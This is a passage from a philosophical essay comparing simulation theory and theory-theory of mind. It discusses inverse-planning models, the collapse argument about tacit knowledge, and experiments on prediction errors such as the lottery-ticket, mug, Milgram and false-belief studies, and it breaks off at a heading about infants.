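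Heal could fairly reply that the program still deals with the agent's subject matter, since it calculates with walls and squares, not with beliefs about them. A person who traced the best route with a finger would certainly be co-cognizing with the agent. But a person could also find the route by following the program's instructions mechanically, without knowing that the numbers stood for a maze. Heal's thesis covers only "usual and central cases", and she might reasonably say that this isn't one.

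A criminal trial is more like the cases she has in mind. Suppose the defendant can prove that he was across town at nine on Sunday evening, but a witness saw him at the scene when her oven clock showed nine. An observer trying to predict the prosecutor's argument might remember that the clocks went back early that morning. If nobody had reset the oven clock, the witness saw him at eight, and the alibi is useless. The observer finds this argument by thinking about clocks. No one has written a planner whose list of possible legal arguments would include it.

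Chess falls between the maze and the trial. Its rules fit on a page, and value iteration could in principle find the best move in every position, but there are far too many positions. Chess programs search selectively instead, and now play better than any human master. But a particular master will not always choose the best move, and a spectator without a program has to study the position himself.

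### Who decides what is relevant

A planner cannot start until the modellers supply its state space (the list of situations it distinguishes), actions and costs. The state in Baker and colleagues' golf example sensibly leaves out the colour of the flag. It also leaves out thunder, although a golfer who hears thunder may well walk off the course. Whoever writes the list judges what matters to a golfer by thinking about golf.

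In the trial example, this judgement is nearly the whole task. Suppose a modeller gives the planner three options: attack the alibi evidence, drop the witness, or argue that the oven clock was an hour fast. If he also enters how likely each is to persuade the jury, the planner will pick the clock argument, but the modeller will already have done the hard part by supplying the options and their chances of success.

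This doesn't mean that the planner's own contribution is always trivial. The computer-server problem of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has a compact description, but finding a good plan in it takes real work. Similarly, meteorologists choose the variables in a weather model, but choosing them doesn't produce the forecast.

As an account of how people understand each other, however, inverse planning leaves out how people think of the possible goals. When the woman in the street turns and runs, a model can compare the bus with the letter box only if both are on its list of goals. In the maze models a person has to supply that list, though some later systems use a language model to judge what is likely. The onlooker thinks of the bus himself because he sees it pulling in and knows what buses are for, which is co-cognition or something very like it.

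The onlooker might still use a theory for the rest. Stich and Nichols describe a hybrid in which an observer simulates how someone's beliefs will change, then applies a tacit theory to predict her decision. Similarly, the onlooker could think about the street to find out what the woman might want, then apply a theory of efficient action to decide which goal fits her movements. So even if Heal is right about how the onlooker recognises the possible goals, the planning step need not be simulation in the reuse sense.

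### A move the observer could not have found

Stich can predict Nichols's answer to a sum by doing the sum himself because the two are about equally good at arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces simulation with a similar example, in which a chess player works out her opponent's next move by imagining what she would decide in the opponent's place. This works less well if the opponent is much stronger.

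Suppose a beginner is watching a chess master play a pupil. He thinks she is equally likely to be trying to win or to be letting the pupil win. He considers the position from her side and expects her to move a pawn. Instead, she puts her queen next to the pupil's king, where a rook can take it.

The beginner sees only that she will lose her queen, which looks like a gift to the pupil. In fact the pupil has to take it with the rook, because the master's knight protects the queen from the king. The rook then fills the king's last escape square, and the knight gives checkmate. With some invented probabilities for the queen move, Bayes' rule gives:

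| What the beginner sees | If she wants to win | If she wants the pupil to win | Probability that she wants to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss of the queen | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The checkmate as well | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Before he notices the checkmate, he is almost certain of the wrong goal. He reasons soundly from the move to the goal, but his probabilities rest on planning that is too weak. If someone points out the knight, he can follow the moves in his head and see why she gave up the queen. Checking a plan is often much easier than finding it, so co-cognition can help him explain a move he could not have used it to predict.

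The beginner could have predicted the queen move with a chess program by entering the position and assuming that the master wanted to win. This would not have been a simulation by Goldman's standard, since the beginner's own thinking does not resemble the master's closely enough to reach the same move. It would not have been co-cognition either, because he could have copied the move from the screen without thinking about the position.

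## Tacit theory and the collapse argument

According to the collapse argument, an onlooker who runs his own planner to predict what the woman at the bus stop will do is using a theory of planning, even though he seems not to need one. His planner embodies the principles of rational choice, so when he applies it to her, he draws on tacit knowledge of those principles, which is how theory theorists think he predicts her actions.

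Dennett's remark about the suspension bridge was an early version of the collapse argument. Goldman answered that an observer already has a mind he can use for the simulation. Robins objects that this shows only that the observer acquired his knowledge differently. A native speaker and a foreign student may know the same grammar, although only the student had lessons.

Whether the collapse argument works depends on what it takes to know a theory tacitly. Behaving as the theory predicts can't be enough, because planets would then tacitly know the law of gravity.

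### When a mechanism counts as knowing a theory

Both sides usually assume an account of tacit knowledge that comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans and was developed by Davies. As Heal states it, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its propositions has a separate counterpart inside the person that causally links explicit premises to explicit conclusions, and if the pattern of causes matches the pattern of logical relations within the theory. Robins illustrates this with reading aloud. A reader might have memorised the pronunciation of "dancer" and "delusional" word by word, or a single inner state might produce the opening sound of every word that begins with d. The reader tacitly knows a rule about the letter only in the second case.

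A planner can pass this test without containing a line such as "agents maximise utility". Suppose the walls of a maze leave an agent two routes to its goal, one made of diagonal steps and one of straight steps. The table gives the probability that the agent takes the diagonal route when β is 1. The last row is for a program that stores the planner's answers in a list.

| | Two diagonal steps or four straight | Three diagonal steps or four straight |
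|---|---|---|
| Planner, diagonal step costs 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Planner, diagonal step costs 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Stored list, first answer changed | 0.88 | 0.44 |

One number in the planner affects every prediction that involves a diagonal step, in any maze and for any goal, but no predictions for corridors without diagonals. The number therefore functions as an axiom about diagonal steps. The list gives the same answers as the planner until someone tampers with it, but its entries have no common source.

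The operation that picks the continuation with the highest utility affects every prediction in which the agent has a choice. It has the same effect as a rule that agents maximise utility, although no such rule is written in the program. If the onlooker's own planner has a similar structure, it also passes the test for tacit theory.

Heal applies this reasoning to an imagined case in which she can "unhook" her heart. When she wonders what will happen to the heart of a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, her own heart receives pretended inputs without her noticing, and the answer "120 beats per minute" comes to mind. The heart's size, layout and muscle each affect a whole class of her answers, so an illness that changed one of these features would change the corresponding answers. Heal argues that, on the Evans-Davies account, she would have a tacit theory of hearts just by having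 a heart she could consult. An unhooked mind would be a tacit theory of minds for the same reason.

One might reject the account for this reason, since hearts don't know anything. Robins reports that Christopher Peacocke, as well as Davies and Tony Stone, would restrict tacit knowledge to systems that represent things. This restriction excludes the heart but doesn't help the simulation theorist much, because a planner represents things such as squares, walls and goals.

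### Knowledge of streets or knowledge of people

The number 1.41 in the planner could represent a fact about grids, that a diagonal step is 1.41 times as long as a straight one, or a claim about agents, that they dislike a diagonal step 1.41 times as much. The planner's causal structure is the same either way, so it doesn't by itself show that the planner contains a theory of minds.

Davies's reply to the collapse argument depends on what the observer imagines. If the observer imagines "I believe that the bus is at the stop" and moves to "I intend to run", the mechanism behind that transition uses statements about mental states, so it could embody a psychological theory. If the observer imagines only that the bus is at the stop, the mechanism uses statements about buses, and any theory it embodies is not about minds.

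Davies and Stone developed this reply in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*. In an example that Robins takes from them, Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B". He adopts both thoughts, concludes A, and predicts that Yvonne believes A. The step to A relies on a rule of logic, which he could follow without knowing that people typically reason by it. Vincent does need one psychological assumption, that Yvonne's mind works as his would in her circumstances, but he uses it only when he adopts her thoughts and when he attributes his conclusion to her.

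Heal doubts that this prevents the collapse. Vincent's ability to get from one thought about what Yvonne believes to another is what needs explaining. If his answers about Yvonne depend on one another as a psychological theory would require, he has the theory, even if his mind stores it in an ingenious form.

Robins adds that Vincent cannot set aside the psychology even in the middle. Suppose Yvonne wants to go to the zoo if it is sunny. She will go if she believes it is sunny, but she may not if she only wants it to be. Vincent will make mistakes unless he keeps track of which thoughts are beliefs and which are desires.

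Robins is right about the mistakes, but he could treat desires and beliefs differently without thinking about either. When the woman at the bus stop decides to run, her planner has to treat catching the bus as something she wants and the position of the bus as a fact, but she does not have to think about her own mind to do this. The maze planner does it with separate inputs for the goal and the map.

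Heal's objection is harder to answer, because the conclusion depends on how much of the onlooker's process one examines. The process as a whole gives answers that follow the pattern of a theory about people, but the part in which he works out how to reach the bus may follow only the pattern of a theory about streets.

Heal accepts the collapse for simulation as Goldman describes it but not for co-cognition. She takes theory theorists to hold that the ability to think about thoughts is separable from the ability to think about their objects, whereas she regards the first as an extension of the second. One ability can extend another without being separate from it, so her view does not imply theirs. She also notes that the collapse argument assumes there is a theory people could know that predicts specific thoughts. The planner's program is such a theory for agents in mazes, so this second defence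 fails there.

### Why desires make collapse more likely

In *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, Ravenscroft sees little risk of collapse when people simulate theoretical reasoning (reasoning about what is true), but a very great risk when they simulate practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do), if that reasoning is Humean. On the Humean view, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so every decision also requires a desire. Ravenscroft thinks there are compelling reasons to accept this view, but he still defends simulation theory.

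The two kinds of reasoning differ in what links their steps. Someone who infers from a bus strike that taxis will be scarce relies on a connection between buses and taxis, but no such connection in the world leads from the open door of the bus to running. The woman runs because she wants to get on, so a general principle that matched this step would seem to need to mention wanting. If people instead reasoned from the thought that it would be good to catch the bus, the principle could be about what is good and would not need to mention desires.

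Inverse planning models practical reasoning, so Ravenscroft's warning applies to it. But we can locate its psychological assumption fairly precisely in the formulas. Given a goal, the value Q of a step depends on the length of the route, so it is a fact about the maze that the planner can compute, and it would also be useful to someone who meant to walk the route himself. The softmax rule, by contrast, is a claim about how agents choose, and it would be false of agents who preferred long routes.

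The division is less clear when costs vary from person to person, as the cost of walking does in the work of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues. A map doesn't show how much someone with a bad knee minds the distance.

### Could simulation be the deeper explanation?

Davies quotes Goldman as holding that the theory-theory requires knowledge of causal generalisations, not just any body of information. Other writers would require sentence-like representations. Davies points out that an observer might use information that is neither law-like nor sentence-like, so refuting a theory-theory restricted in these ways would not show that the observer simulates.

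Goldman also thinks there is a "tolerably clear contrast" between theory and simulation, so he finds any account of tacit knowledge that erases it implausible. Currie and Ravenscroft agree that the collapse discredits the account. Robins replies that they offer no replacement, and that the account is useful to experimenters. For example, psychologists ask English readers to pronounce invented words such as "gebful" and "gebic" to find out which spelling rules they tacitly know. She thinks researchers already study mindreading similarly, by looking for the theory whose structure fits people's answers.

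In *Simulation, theory and collapse*, Wringe (2009) argues that the collapse argument does not refute even the kind of simulation theory it was aimed at. According to Robins, Wringe allows that a tacit theory can explain whatever simulation explains, but holds that the simulation explanation may be deeper. If the onlooker tacitly knows how people choose because he has a planner he can run, then facts about simulation make the theory explanation true. Showing that the onlooker has some tacit theory would not show that he simulates.

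Robins answers that any detailed version of the theory-theory would have the same advantage over the bare claim that people know some theory. This seems right, so depth cannot be a reason to prefer simulation before the evidence is in. But it doesn't make the two explanations equivalent. Robins allows that Goldman's account may turn out to be the best, although she would classify it as a kind of theory-theory.

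The unhooked heart suggests a difference that remains whatever labels we use. Heal remarks that it makes no sense to suppose she could forget part of the theory her heart embodies. An observer who stored his knowledge of planning separately from his own planner could lose the information that agents take shortcuts and still take them himself, but one who consulted his own planner could not lose one without the other. Davies notes that theory theorists might have to defend the claim that people have two copies of the same theory, one for making decisions and one for interpreting others. As with Heal's two planners, only evidence about people could settle how many copies they have.

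### Perner's case for a mixture

The developmental psychologist Josef Perner thinks people need both methods. In *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (1994), he distinguishes simulating the content of someone's thoughts from simulating their attitude, such as believing or pretending. If Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and hears that Maria is Italian, an observer can suppose both things, infer that Maria likes pasta, and attribute this conclusion to Sven. The inference depends on the content of Sven's thoughts, so if he merely wished that all Italians liked pasta and that Maria were Italian, the observer could use much the same inference to work out what else he would wish.

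Attitudes are harder to simulate. An observer who imagines being followed down a dark alley may actually feel uneasy, and so learn what someone in the alley would feel. But imagining that the chocolates are on the top shelf does not make him believe they are. Perner argues that to simulate John believing this, rather than pretending it, the observer has to stipulate from the start that John believes it, and that stipulation comes from a theory.

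He supports this with an experiment on children. John puts some chocolates on the top shelf, and while he is out someone moves them to the bottom shelf, so he wrongly thinks he knows where they are. In the original study, by Perner and Deborrah Howes, five- and six-year-olds could say where John thought the chocolates were. But many expected him to say "no" when asked whether he knew where they were. Perner argues that this is hard to explain if the children were simulating John. They must have imagined his situation correctly to answer the first question, and the same simulation should have let them answer the second.

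Davies objected that the question about knowing had the children imagine going to the park and talking to John, which might have distracted them from imagining being John. He suggested using the same wording to ask where John would say the chocolates were. A follow-up with 30 children, most of them close to five years old, made nearly that comparison, with the possible answers on cards. Seventy percent correctly predicted where John would say the chocolates were, but only 33% predicted that he would say he knew where they were. The same children also predicted what Mary would say, and 37% correctly expected her to say that John knew, although simulating Mary's view of John should have been harder than simulating John.

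Davies had also pointed out that even a minimal grasp of knowledge involves a little theory, namely the rule that nobody can know something false. Children who could see that John was wrong may have applied this rule at the wrong moment. In that case, they could have simulated John successfully and then let the rule override the result, which would be a mixture of simulation and theory.

Perner makes the general case in a chapter of a book that Carruthers and Smith edited. He defines simulation as the use of "predication-implicit" knowledge about the mind, which is roughly know-how that a person uses without ascribing it to anyone. The observer who reasons about Maria knows how to draw the inference but does not represent it as something Sven does. Perner argues that, by this definition, every use of a theory of mind includes some simulation, because the theorist still relies on his own unspoken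 understanding of whatever the other person is thinking about. He also thinks the experimental evidence rules out pure simulation, which leaves a mixture of theory and simulation as the only viable position.

### A model with one theory for oneself and one for others

Asakura and Inui (2016), in *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children*, express a mixture of theory-theory and simulation theory as a set of equations. They model a task in which a child sees a plaster box, expects plasters, and finds a toy pig inside. The experimenter closes the box and introduces Peter, who has never looked inside. The child has to say what Peter thinks is in the box.

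In the model, the child has two small causal networks, one for herself and one for Peter. In both, what a person believes depends on what is in the box and on whether the person has seen inside. The child answers in one of two ways:

- With probability π_B, she uses the network for Peter. She recognises with probability π_V that he has not seen inside, and if she does, she almost always concludes that he expects plasters. Asakura and Inui call this theory.
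- With probability 1 − π_B, she uses the network for herself, which says "pig", and copies the answer to Peter. They call this simulation.

Two small error rates complete the model. The child forgets what she saw with probability δ, and with probability ε she thinks that Peter might expect something other than plasters. The probability that she answers correctly is

P(correct) = π_B × π_V × (1 − ε) + (1 − π_B × π_V) × δ

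When both error rates are close to zero, this is roughly π_B × π_V. Psychologists measure the two abilities with easier tasks, one about people who hold different opinions and one about people who lack information. If 80% of a group pass the first task and 70% pass the second, the model predicts that about 56% will pass the false-belief task. Asakura and Inui report that the model fits several data sets from preschool children well.

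The fit is weaker evidence for a mixture of theory and simulation than it may appear, because any account on which a child needs two independent abilities to pass would predict the same product. "Simulation" here also means copying one's own present belief, which gives the wrong answer unless the child has forgotten about the pig. Gordon calls this total projection, but he thinks mature simulators adjust for differences between themselves and the other person. A child who imagined never having opened the box would get the right answer by simulating.

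The network for the self is also an explicit model of how the child's own beliefs change. Asakura and Inui describe this as a rule-based form of simulation. Since both networks have the same structure, the model is more like Davies's two copies of one theory than a mind that runs its own mechanism on someone else's inputs. The model predicts beliefs and contains no planner, so it does not show how an observer would use Peter's belief to predict what he does next.

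### Theory and reuse within an inverse planner

An inverse planner is easier to divide. For the onlooker who sees the woman turn and run, the parts are:

| Part of the model | What it contributes | Could his own planner supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over goals | How likely people here are to want the bus or the letter box | No |
| Search for a route | The best way to reach each goal | Yes |
| Softmax rule | How reliably she takes the best way | Yes, if her lapses resemble his |
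| Bayes' rule | How far her movements support each goal | No |

The prior is the part most like a theory of people. The onlooker might base it on how often he takes the bus himself, but he would still need to assume that strangers are like him in this respect. Bayes' rule is a general rule for weighing evidence, and a doctor could use it to choose between diagnoses. Even if the onlooker uses it in his own thinking, applying it to the woman doesn't simulate her, because she isn't trying to infer her own goal.

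Davies describes a different mixture of simulation and theory, in which people use simulation to come up with hypotheses about someone's behaviour and then evaluate them with a theory. An inverse planner that reuses the onlooker's own planning instead uses simulation to help test hypotheses that come from elsewhere.

A single act of imagination is not enough for the softmax row. In the earlier worked example, an agent goes left although a gap on the right offers a shortcut to goal B. An onlooker who imagines just once that he wants B will probably decide to go right. If he assumes that anyone heading for B would do the same, he will rule out B and become certain of A, whereas the model gives A a probability of only 0.77. To get a graded answer from his own planner, he has to run it repeatedly and notice how often it goes left, or sense how close the decision was. Otherwise he needs general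 knowledge of how often people miss shortcuts, and that part of the model is again a theory.

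## What errors of prediction show

If an observer uses his own decision-making to predict other people, the quirks in how he decides should appear in his predictions, including quirks he has never noticed. If he applies a theory instead, he will make mistakes wherever the theory is wrong, even about people who decide exactly as he does. His mistakes could therefore show which method he uses, even if his correct predictions are consistent with both methods.

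### Ignorance that should not matter

In 1992, Stich and Nichols turned this idea into a test. They call an ability cognitively penetrable if it depends on what a person knows or doesn't know about the subject. With a simulation, they write, "what you don't know won't hurt you". In their aeroplane example, a calculation can miss an effect that the textbook leaves out, but the model in the wind tunnel will still show it.

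Nichols, Stich and colleagues adapted the term "impenetrable" from Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it more narrowly. He called an ability impenetrable if beliefs and desires outside its own store of information do not affect it. They point out in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* that a sealed-off store of knowledge about minds would be impenetrable in his sense but penetrable in theirs, because any gap in the store would still make predictions wrong.

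The test requires a quirk that most people have and few know about. One of Stich and Nichols's examples is a sham consumer survey in which shoppers judged the quality of identical nightgowns or tights. The shoppers strongly preferred the items on the right, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them. People who imagine taking the survey expect to choose at random.

Another example is a football pool that the psychologist Ellen Langer ran in an insurance office. She sold tickets for $1, letting some buyers choose a ticket and handing others one. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen one asked for $8.67. When Stich described the situation to large classes of students, almost none of them predicted such a difference.

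A simulation theorist can explain a wrong prediction in two ways. Either the observer's decision-making differs from the other person's, or the observer gave it the wrong pretended beliefs and desires. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris gave the second explanation. Stich's students heard about both groups of buyers within a couple of minutes, whereas each of Langer's buyers knew only their own situation and had held the ticket for days. Stich and Nichols accepted this criticism and designed a better experiment.

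### The lottery tickets

Nichols and his co-authors told 30 people that they would judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical and would be entered in a $30 lottery as a reward. Half chose one of three tickets, and the other half received a ticket without choosing it. After people had judged sentences for about five minutes, the experimenter asked each person to name a price for selling the ticket back.

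Other people from the same population then watched a video of a man going through this procedure. One group of 38 saw him choose his ticket, and another group of 39 saw him receive one. Both groups predicted his grammar answers and his price. A few people predicted implausibly high prices, so the researchers also calculated the averages without predictions above $15.

| Average price | No choice | Choice |
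|---|---|---|
| Asked by Langer's buyers | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| Asked in the new experiment | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Predicted from the video | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Predicted, without prices above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the predictions was statistically significant, although the same observers got 84% of the grammar answers right. Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers had used a theory of mind that did not include the effect of choosing. The observers had seen everything that happened and would presumably have shown the effect themselves if given tickets.

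This is a much better experiment than the classroom poll, but it depends on a difference in prices that Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues could not reproduce. Nichols, Stich and Leslie replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995) that their argument did not require the effect to be easy to reproduce, because their own ticket-holders had shown it and an observer who simulates should predict the outcome, "whatever that outcome was".

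That reply works only if choosing caused the difference. Asking prices vary greatly from person to person, and with 15 people in each group, a few who happened to ask for a lot could have produced much of the gap. The observers could not have predicted by simulation which group those people would end up in. The man in the video was also a confederate of the experimenters, so the observers were predicting a price that nobody had sincerely set.

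The best recent evidence on the effect comes from Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of theirs. Those who picked rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 on their number. Choice rarely made people feel more likely to win. When it did, some participants already believed that certain options were luckier, and choosing let them take those options.

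If choosing a ticket is supposed to make people wrongly think they are more likely to win, then observers who expected no difference were largely right, and their predictions are no evidence against simulation. But these experiments measured confidence and bets, not resale prices. Klusowski and colleagues suggest that people may ask more for a ticket they chose because they like the picture on it, or because they would regret selling it if it won. Choosing could therefore still raise prices, but 30 people are too few to show that it does.

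### Nightgowns and mugs

The preference for the item on the right has also turned out to be limited. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found that it appears only when the items are arranged in a specific way, and that people can predict it correctly if they have adequate material for imagining the situation. By Stich and Nichols's own reasoning, this supports simulation, because a more vivid picture of the display helps someone who can feel drawn to the item on the right but shouldn't help someone whose theory leaves out the effects of position.

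The endowment effect is more robust. People ask more for an object they own than they would pay, or give up, to get it. Nichols and colleagues describe an experiment in which George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed a university class a mug with the school's logo. About half the students, chosen at random, imagined owning the mug and predicted the price at which they would exchange it. Then everyone received a mug and made the real decision. In one group, students predicted an average of $3.73 but wanted an average of $5.40 once they owned the mug. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

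The predictor and the person predicted are the same in this case, so the mistake can't come from a difference between two minds. Nichols and colleagues also think it implausible that the pretend inputs caused it. They write that if people cannot even imagine owning a mug they have just examined, it is a mystery why everyday predictions succeed so often.

But imagining that one owns a mug may not produce the attachment that comes with owning it. As Perner argued about belief, people can imagine the content of a state without being in that state. A student could then simulate the decision correctly and still predict too low a price, because she gave the mug the value it had for her before she owned it. Many everyday predictions could still succeed because they do not depend on such feelings. The result is strong evidence against the view that simulation reproduces the other person's feelings,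 but weaker evidence against the view that it reproduces only their reasoning.

### The direction of mistakes

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues from the pattern of people's errors as well as from their existence. Her first example is an inner tube that shoots out of a spiral waterslide above a pool. Many people think the tube will continue to curve through the air, and almost nobody thinks it will curve the other way. If people used a scale model of the slide, they might misread where the model tube landed, but their errors would be spread evenly around the right answer, so errors in a single direction suggest a false belief about motion.

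The analogy is helpful, but a model can also err in a single direction. If the scale model had a rougher surface than the real slide, every tube would come out too slowly. A one-sided error shows that something is consistently wrong with the method. Saxe has to show that a simulation would not produce the particular errors people make.

Saxe's clearest case comes from an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow beads. The experimenter secretly moves a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most four-year-olds answer "red". A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult didn't know, and a child who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say "green". Saxe thinks the children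 apply an oversimplified rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

Stich and Nichols describe a similar problem with inference in experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues. Two children see that a container holds only chocolate nuts. Without letting the second child see, the experimenter moves one nut into a bag, but tells her that something from the container is now in the bag. Four-year-olds easily work out what is in the bag when they are in this situation themselves, yet most deny that the other child knows. Six-year-olds generally get it right. The younger children have the information they need and can make the inference, but they don't expect someone else to make it.

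Adults have false beliefs about minds too. According to Saxe, they expect people's reasoning to be closer to the norms of logic and probability than it is, which is why famous experiments in social psychology seem shocking. But adults are also sometimes too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriages. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouses to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who did not know the couples expected this even more strongly.

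Saxe anticipates the reply that the simulations had the wrong inputs. She accepts it for some errors, but thinks simulation theorists also have to explain why the inputs were wrong in these particular ways. They could say that the observer's theory of mind selects the inputs, but that account would mix theory with simulation and lose the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

By 2003, Nichols and Stich had moved some way towards a mixture of simulation and theory. Saxe reports that they had come to presume that accurate mindreading comes from simulation and inaccurate mindreading from theory. She disagrees, because people keep a rule of thumb only if it usually works. An accurate prediction may therefore come from a theory, so accuracy alone doesn't show that someone is simulating.

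### Biases that an observer does not catch

Short and Riggs (2016) give the most detailed reply to Saxe in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*. They propose that an observer often reasons without the bias that affects the person he is simulating, because he isn't in the emotional situation that triggers it. The observer may also reason slowly about a decision that the other person made quickly.

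Short and Riggs's main example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. An experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 of the 40 continued to the end. Milgram had described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale, who predicted that between 0 and 3 people in 100 would do so. Short and Riggs point out that the students were reflecting calmly, while many participants were in extreme distress and had an authority figure standing over them. The students might therefore have reached a different answer even if their decision-making worked just like the participants'.

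This explanation fits Milgram's results well, but it is too easy to extend, because whenever observers fail to predict a bias, a simulation theorist can say that the bias was not active in them. Short and Riggs offer one independent check. Participants in another study guessed which suicide notes were real, received false reports of how well they had done, and then learned that the reports were false. Those told they had succeeded still believed they were good at the task. Students who only hear about the experiment usually expect people to drop such a belief, but observers who watched through a one-way mirror also kept it.

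However, those observers were judging the participants' ability, not predicting what the participants would believe about themselves. Their answers show that watching the experiment can trigger the bias. To show that watching also improves a simulation, researchers would have to ask the same observers what the participants now believed about themselves.

The married couples are a harder case. Short and Riggs suggest that people claim too much responsibility for everything because they remember their own actions more easily than their spouse's, and that observers fail to simulate this effect of memory. But if observers had merely left out a bias, they would have expected fair answers. They expected self-serving ones, so something must have added a bias that the couples did not have. When Kruger and Gilovich asked the students to explain their predictions, 83% described people as motivated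 to look good in at least one of the cases. The students seem to have relied on a theory that was wrong about these couples.

Short and Riggs explain the bead error differently. To take the adult's point of view, the child has to ignore that the bead is green. If she is still suppressing "green" when she answers, "red" is the only colour left. This explains the error as well as Saxe's rule does. Short and Riggs attribute the later improvement to better cognitive control, so children who are better at holding back an unwanted answer should make fewer of these mistakes, even if they have learned nothing new about ignorance.

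The chocolate nuts result is harder to explain this way, because a child who had suppressed her own conclusion could reach it again from what the other child knew. Of the results so far, this one and the one about married couples fit a theory best. But they concern what someone knows and how someone assigns credit, not planning, so an observer could use a theory for both and still use his own planner to predict what people will do.

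### Seeing oneself in others

Other errors are egocentric. Children and adults overestimate how much of their own knowledge other people share, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Saxe agrees that simulation theory easily explains this, because on that theory the observer has failed to leave his own knowledge out of the simulation's inputs.

People also overestimate how many others would choose as they do. Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "REPENT". Short and Riggs report that students who agreed thought 60% of their fellow students would too, while those who refused thought only 27% would. Short and Riggs ask what could be stronger evidence for simulation.

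But a theorist could make estimates like these by treating her own choice as evidence. Suppose she starts out thinking that the proportion of students who would wear the sign is equally likely to be any percentage from 0 to 100. Bayes' rule then raises her estimate from 50% to 67% if she would wear it herself, and lowers it to 33% if she wouldn't. These two estimates differ by 33 percentage points, as do 60% and 27%. Real students know something about their classmates, so their own choice should change their estimates less than this, but a gap of this size still does not require simulation.

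The two explanations make different predictions if the students also learn how others chose. Suppose each student hears that 25 out of 50 randomly selected classmates agreed to wear the sign. By the same calculation, a student who would wear it should now estimate 51%, and one who wouldn't should estimate 49%. If a large gap remained, the students would be giving their own choice more weight than a good theorist would. But they might still only be starting from their own preferences. In that case, the gap, like the brain-imaging study of preferences that Gordon cites, would be evidence about the planner's inputs but not about which planner receives them.

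The mug experiment has the same limitation. Theorists on Stich and Nichols's side attribute the low predictions to a gap in the students' theory of mind, but the predictions are also egocentric, since students who did not yet own a mug predicted that they would value it about as much as they did at the time.

### What an inverse planner would get wrong

Baker and colleagues' version of inverse planning would make several of the mistakes that Stich and Nichols describe. If a shopper chooses among four identical nightgowns, the softmax rule gives each one a probability of 25%, whatever the value of β. The rule accounts for random slips but not for a preference for the right-hand side. The model would also predict the same price for a mug before and after someone owned it, unless its designers added a reward for ownership. If people used such a model as a theory, both effects would surprise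 them, as they usually do. They would also tend to overestimate how rational others are, as Saxe says people do.

But people who reused their own planner could make the same mistakes. Owning the mug might change its value before any planning starts, so the planner could work perfectly and still give the wrong price. To test whether observers reuse their planners, researchers need to study flaws in the planning itself, such as a tendency to look only one step ahead.

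The maze of doors, keys and gems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used offers a good opportunity. Suppose a player has one key and stands near a locked door. A yellow gem lies just behind the door, and a blue gem lies behind a second door further on. To reach the blue gem, he must first fetch another key. Assume that the gems are equally likely goals and that a player who wants yellow goes straight to the door 95% of the time. A player who wants blue and plans perfectly, apart from rare slips, does so only 5% of the time. One who often overlooks the second door does so 60% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the player wants the blue gem:

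| What the player does | Observer assumes near-perfect planning | Observer overlooks doors and reuses her own planner |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the door | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Fetches the other key first | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The two observers nearly agree about the player who plans well, but not about the one who may have blundered. The first observer explains that player's route by his goal, while the second takes seriously the possibility that he made a mistake she might have made herself. It will therefore be hard to tell the observers apart in studies that show people only efficient paths.

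An observer can also use a theory to predict blunders. If she knows that people often overlook the second door, she will arrive at 0.39 even if she never overlooks it herself. In the pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people's judgements fit the model with limited planning better. That result is therefore consistent both with observers applying a theory that planners are limited and with observers reusing their own limited planner.

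Comparing observers, as Baker and colleagues proposed in 2009, would be more informative. If observers reuse their own planners, those who often overlook the second door should be slower to rule out blue than those who seldom do, even when they watch the same player. The mug experiment also measured both people's own choices and their predictions, but the choices involved hardly any planning. An observer who predicts from a theory might also have based it on her own mistakes. It would help to show everyone many other players first, because she should then rely less on her own case, as in the sign example.

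Habits raise a separate problem, because someone acting from habit may not be planning. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman et al., 2016) examines how people attribute others' actions to habit rather than to a plan. Suppose a man who has moved house drives to his old address after work. An inverse planner that assumes he chose the route for its destination will conclude that he wanted to go there, perhaps to visit someone. An onlooker may instead think he drove there out of habit.

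A theory of mind can include habits by adding the rule that people tend to repeat what they have often done. Habits are harder to predict by reusing one's own mental processes. Suppose a man drives to his old house by mistake, out of habit. An onlooker has habits too, but he has not driven that route hundreds of times, and imagining that he has will not give him the man's habit. He could remember a similar lapse of his own, but he would still have to know that the two cases were alike because of repetition and not because of some wish to see the old house.

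## Infants, unfamiliar bodies and one's own experience of acting

Infants watch people and animals do many things that infants cannot yet do. If an infant interpreted these actions by running her own planner, we might expect her to struggle with those she has never been able to plan or carry out. If she instead applied a theory of efficient action, she would need only the relevant facts about the agent and its surroundings.

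### A shape that jumps over nothing

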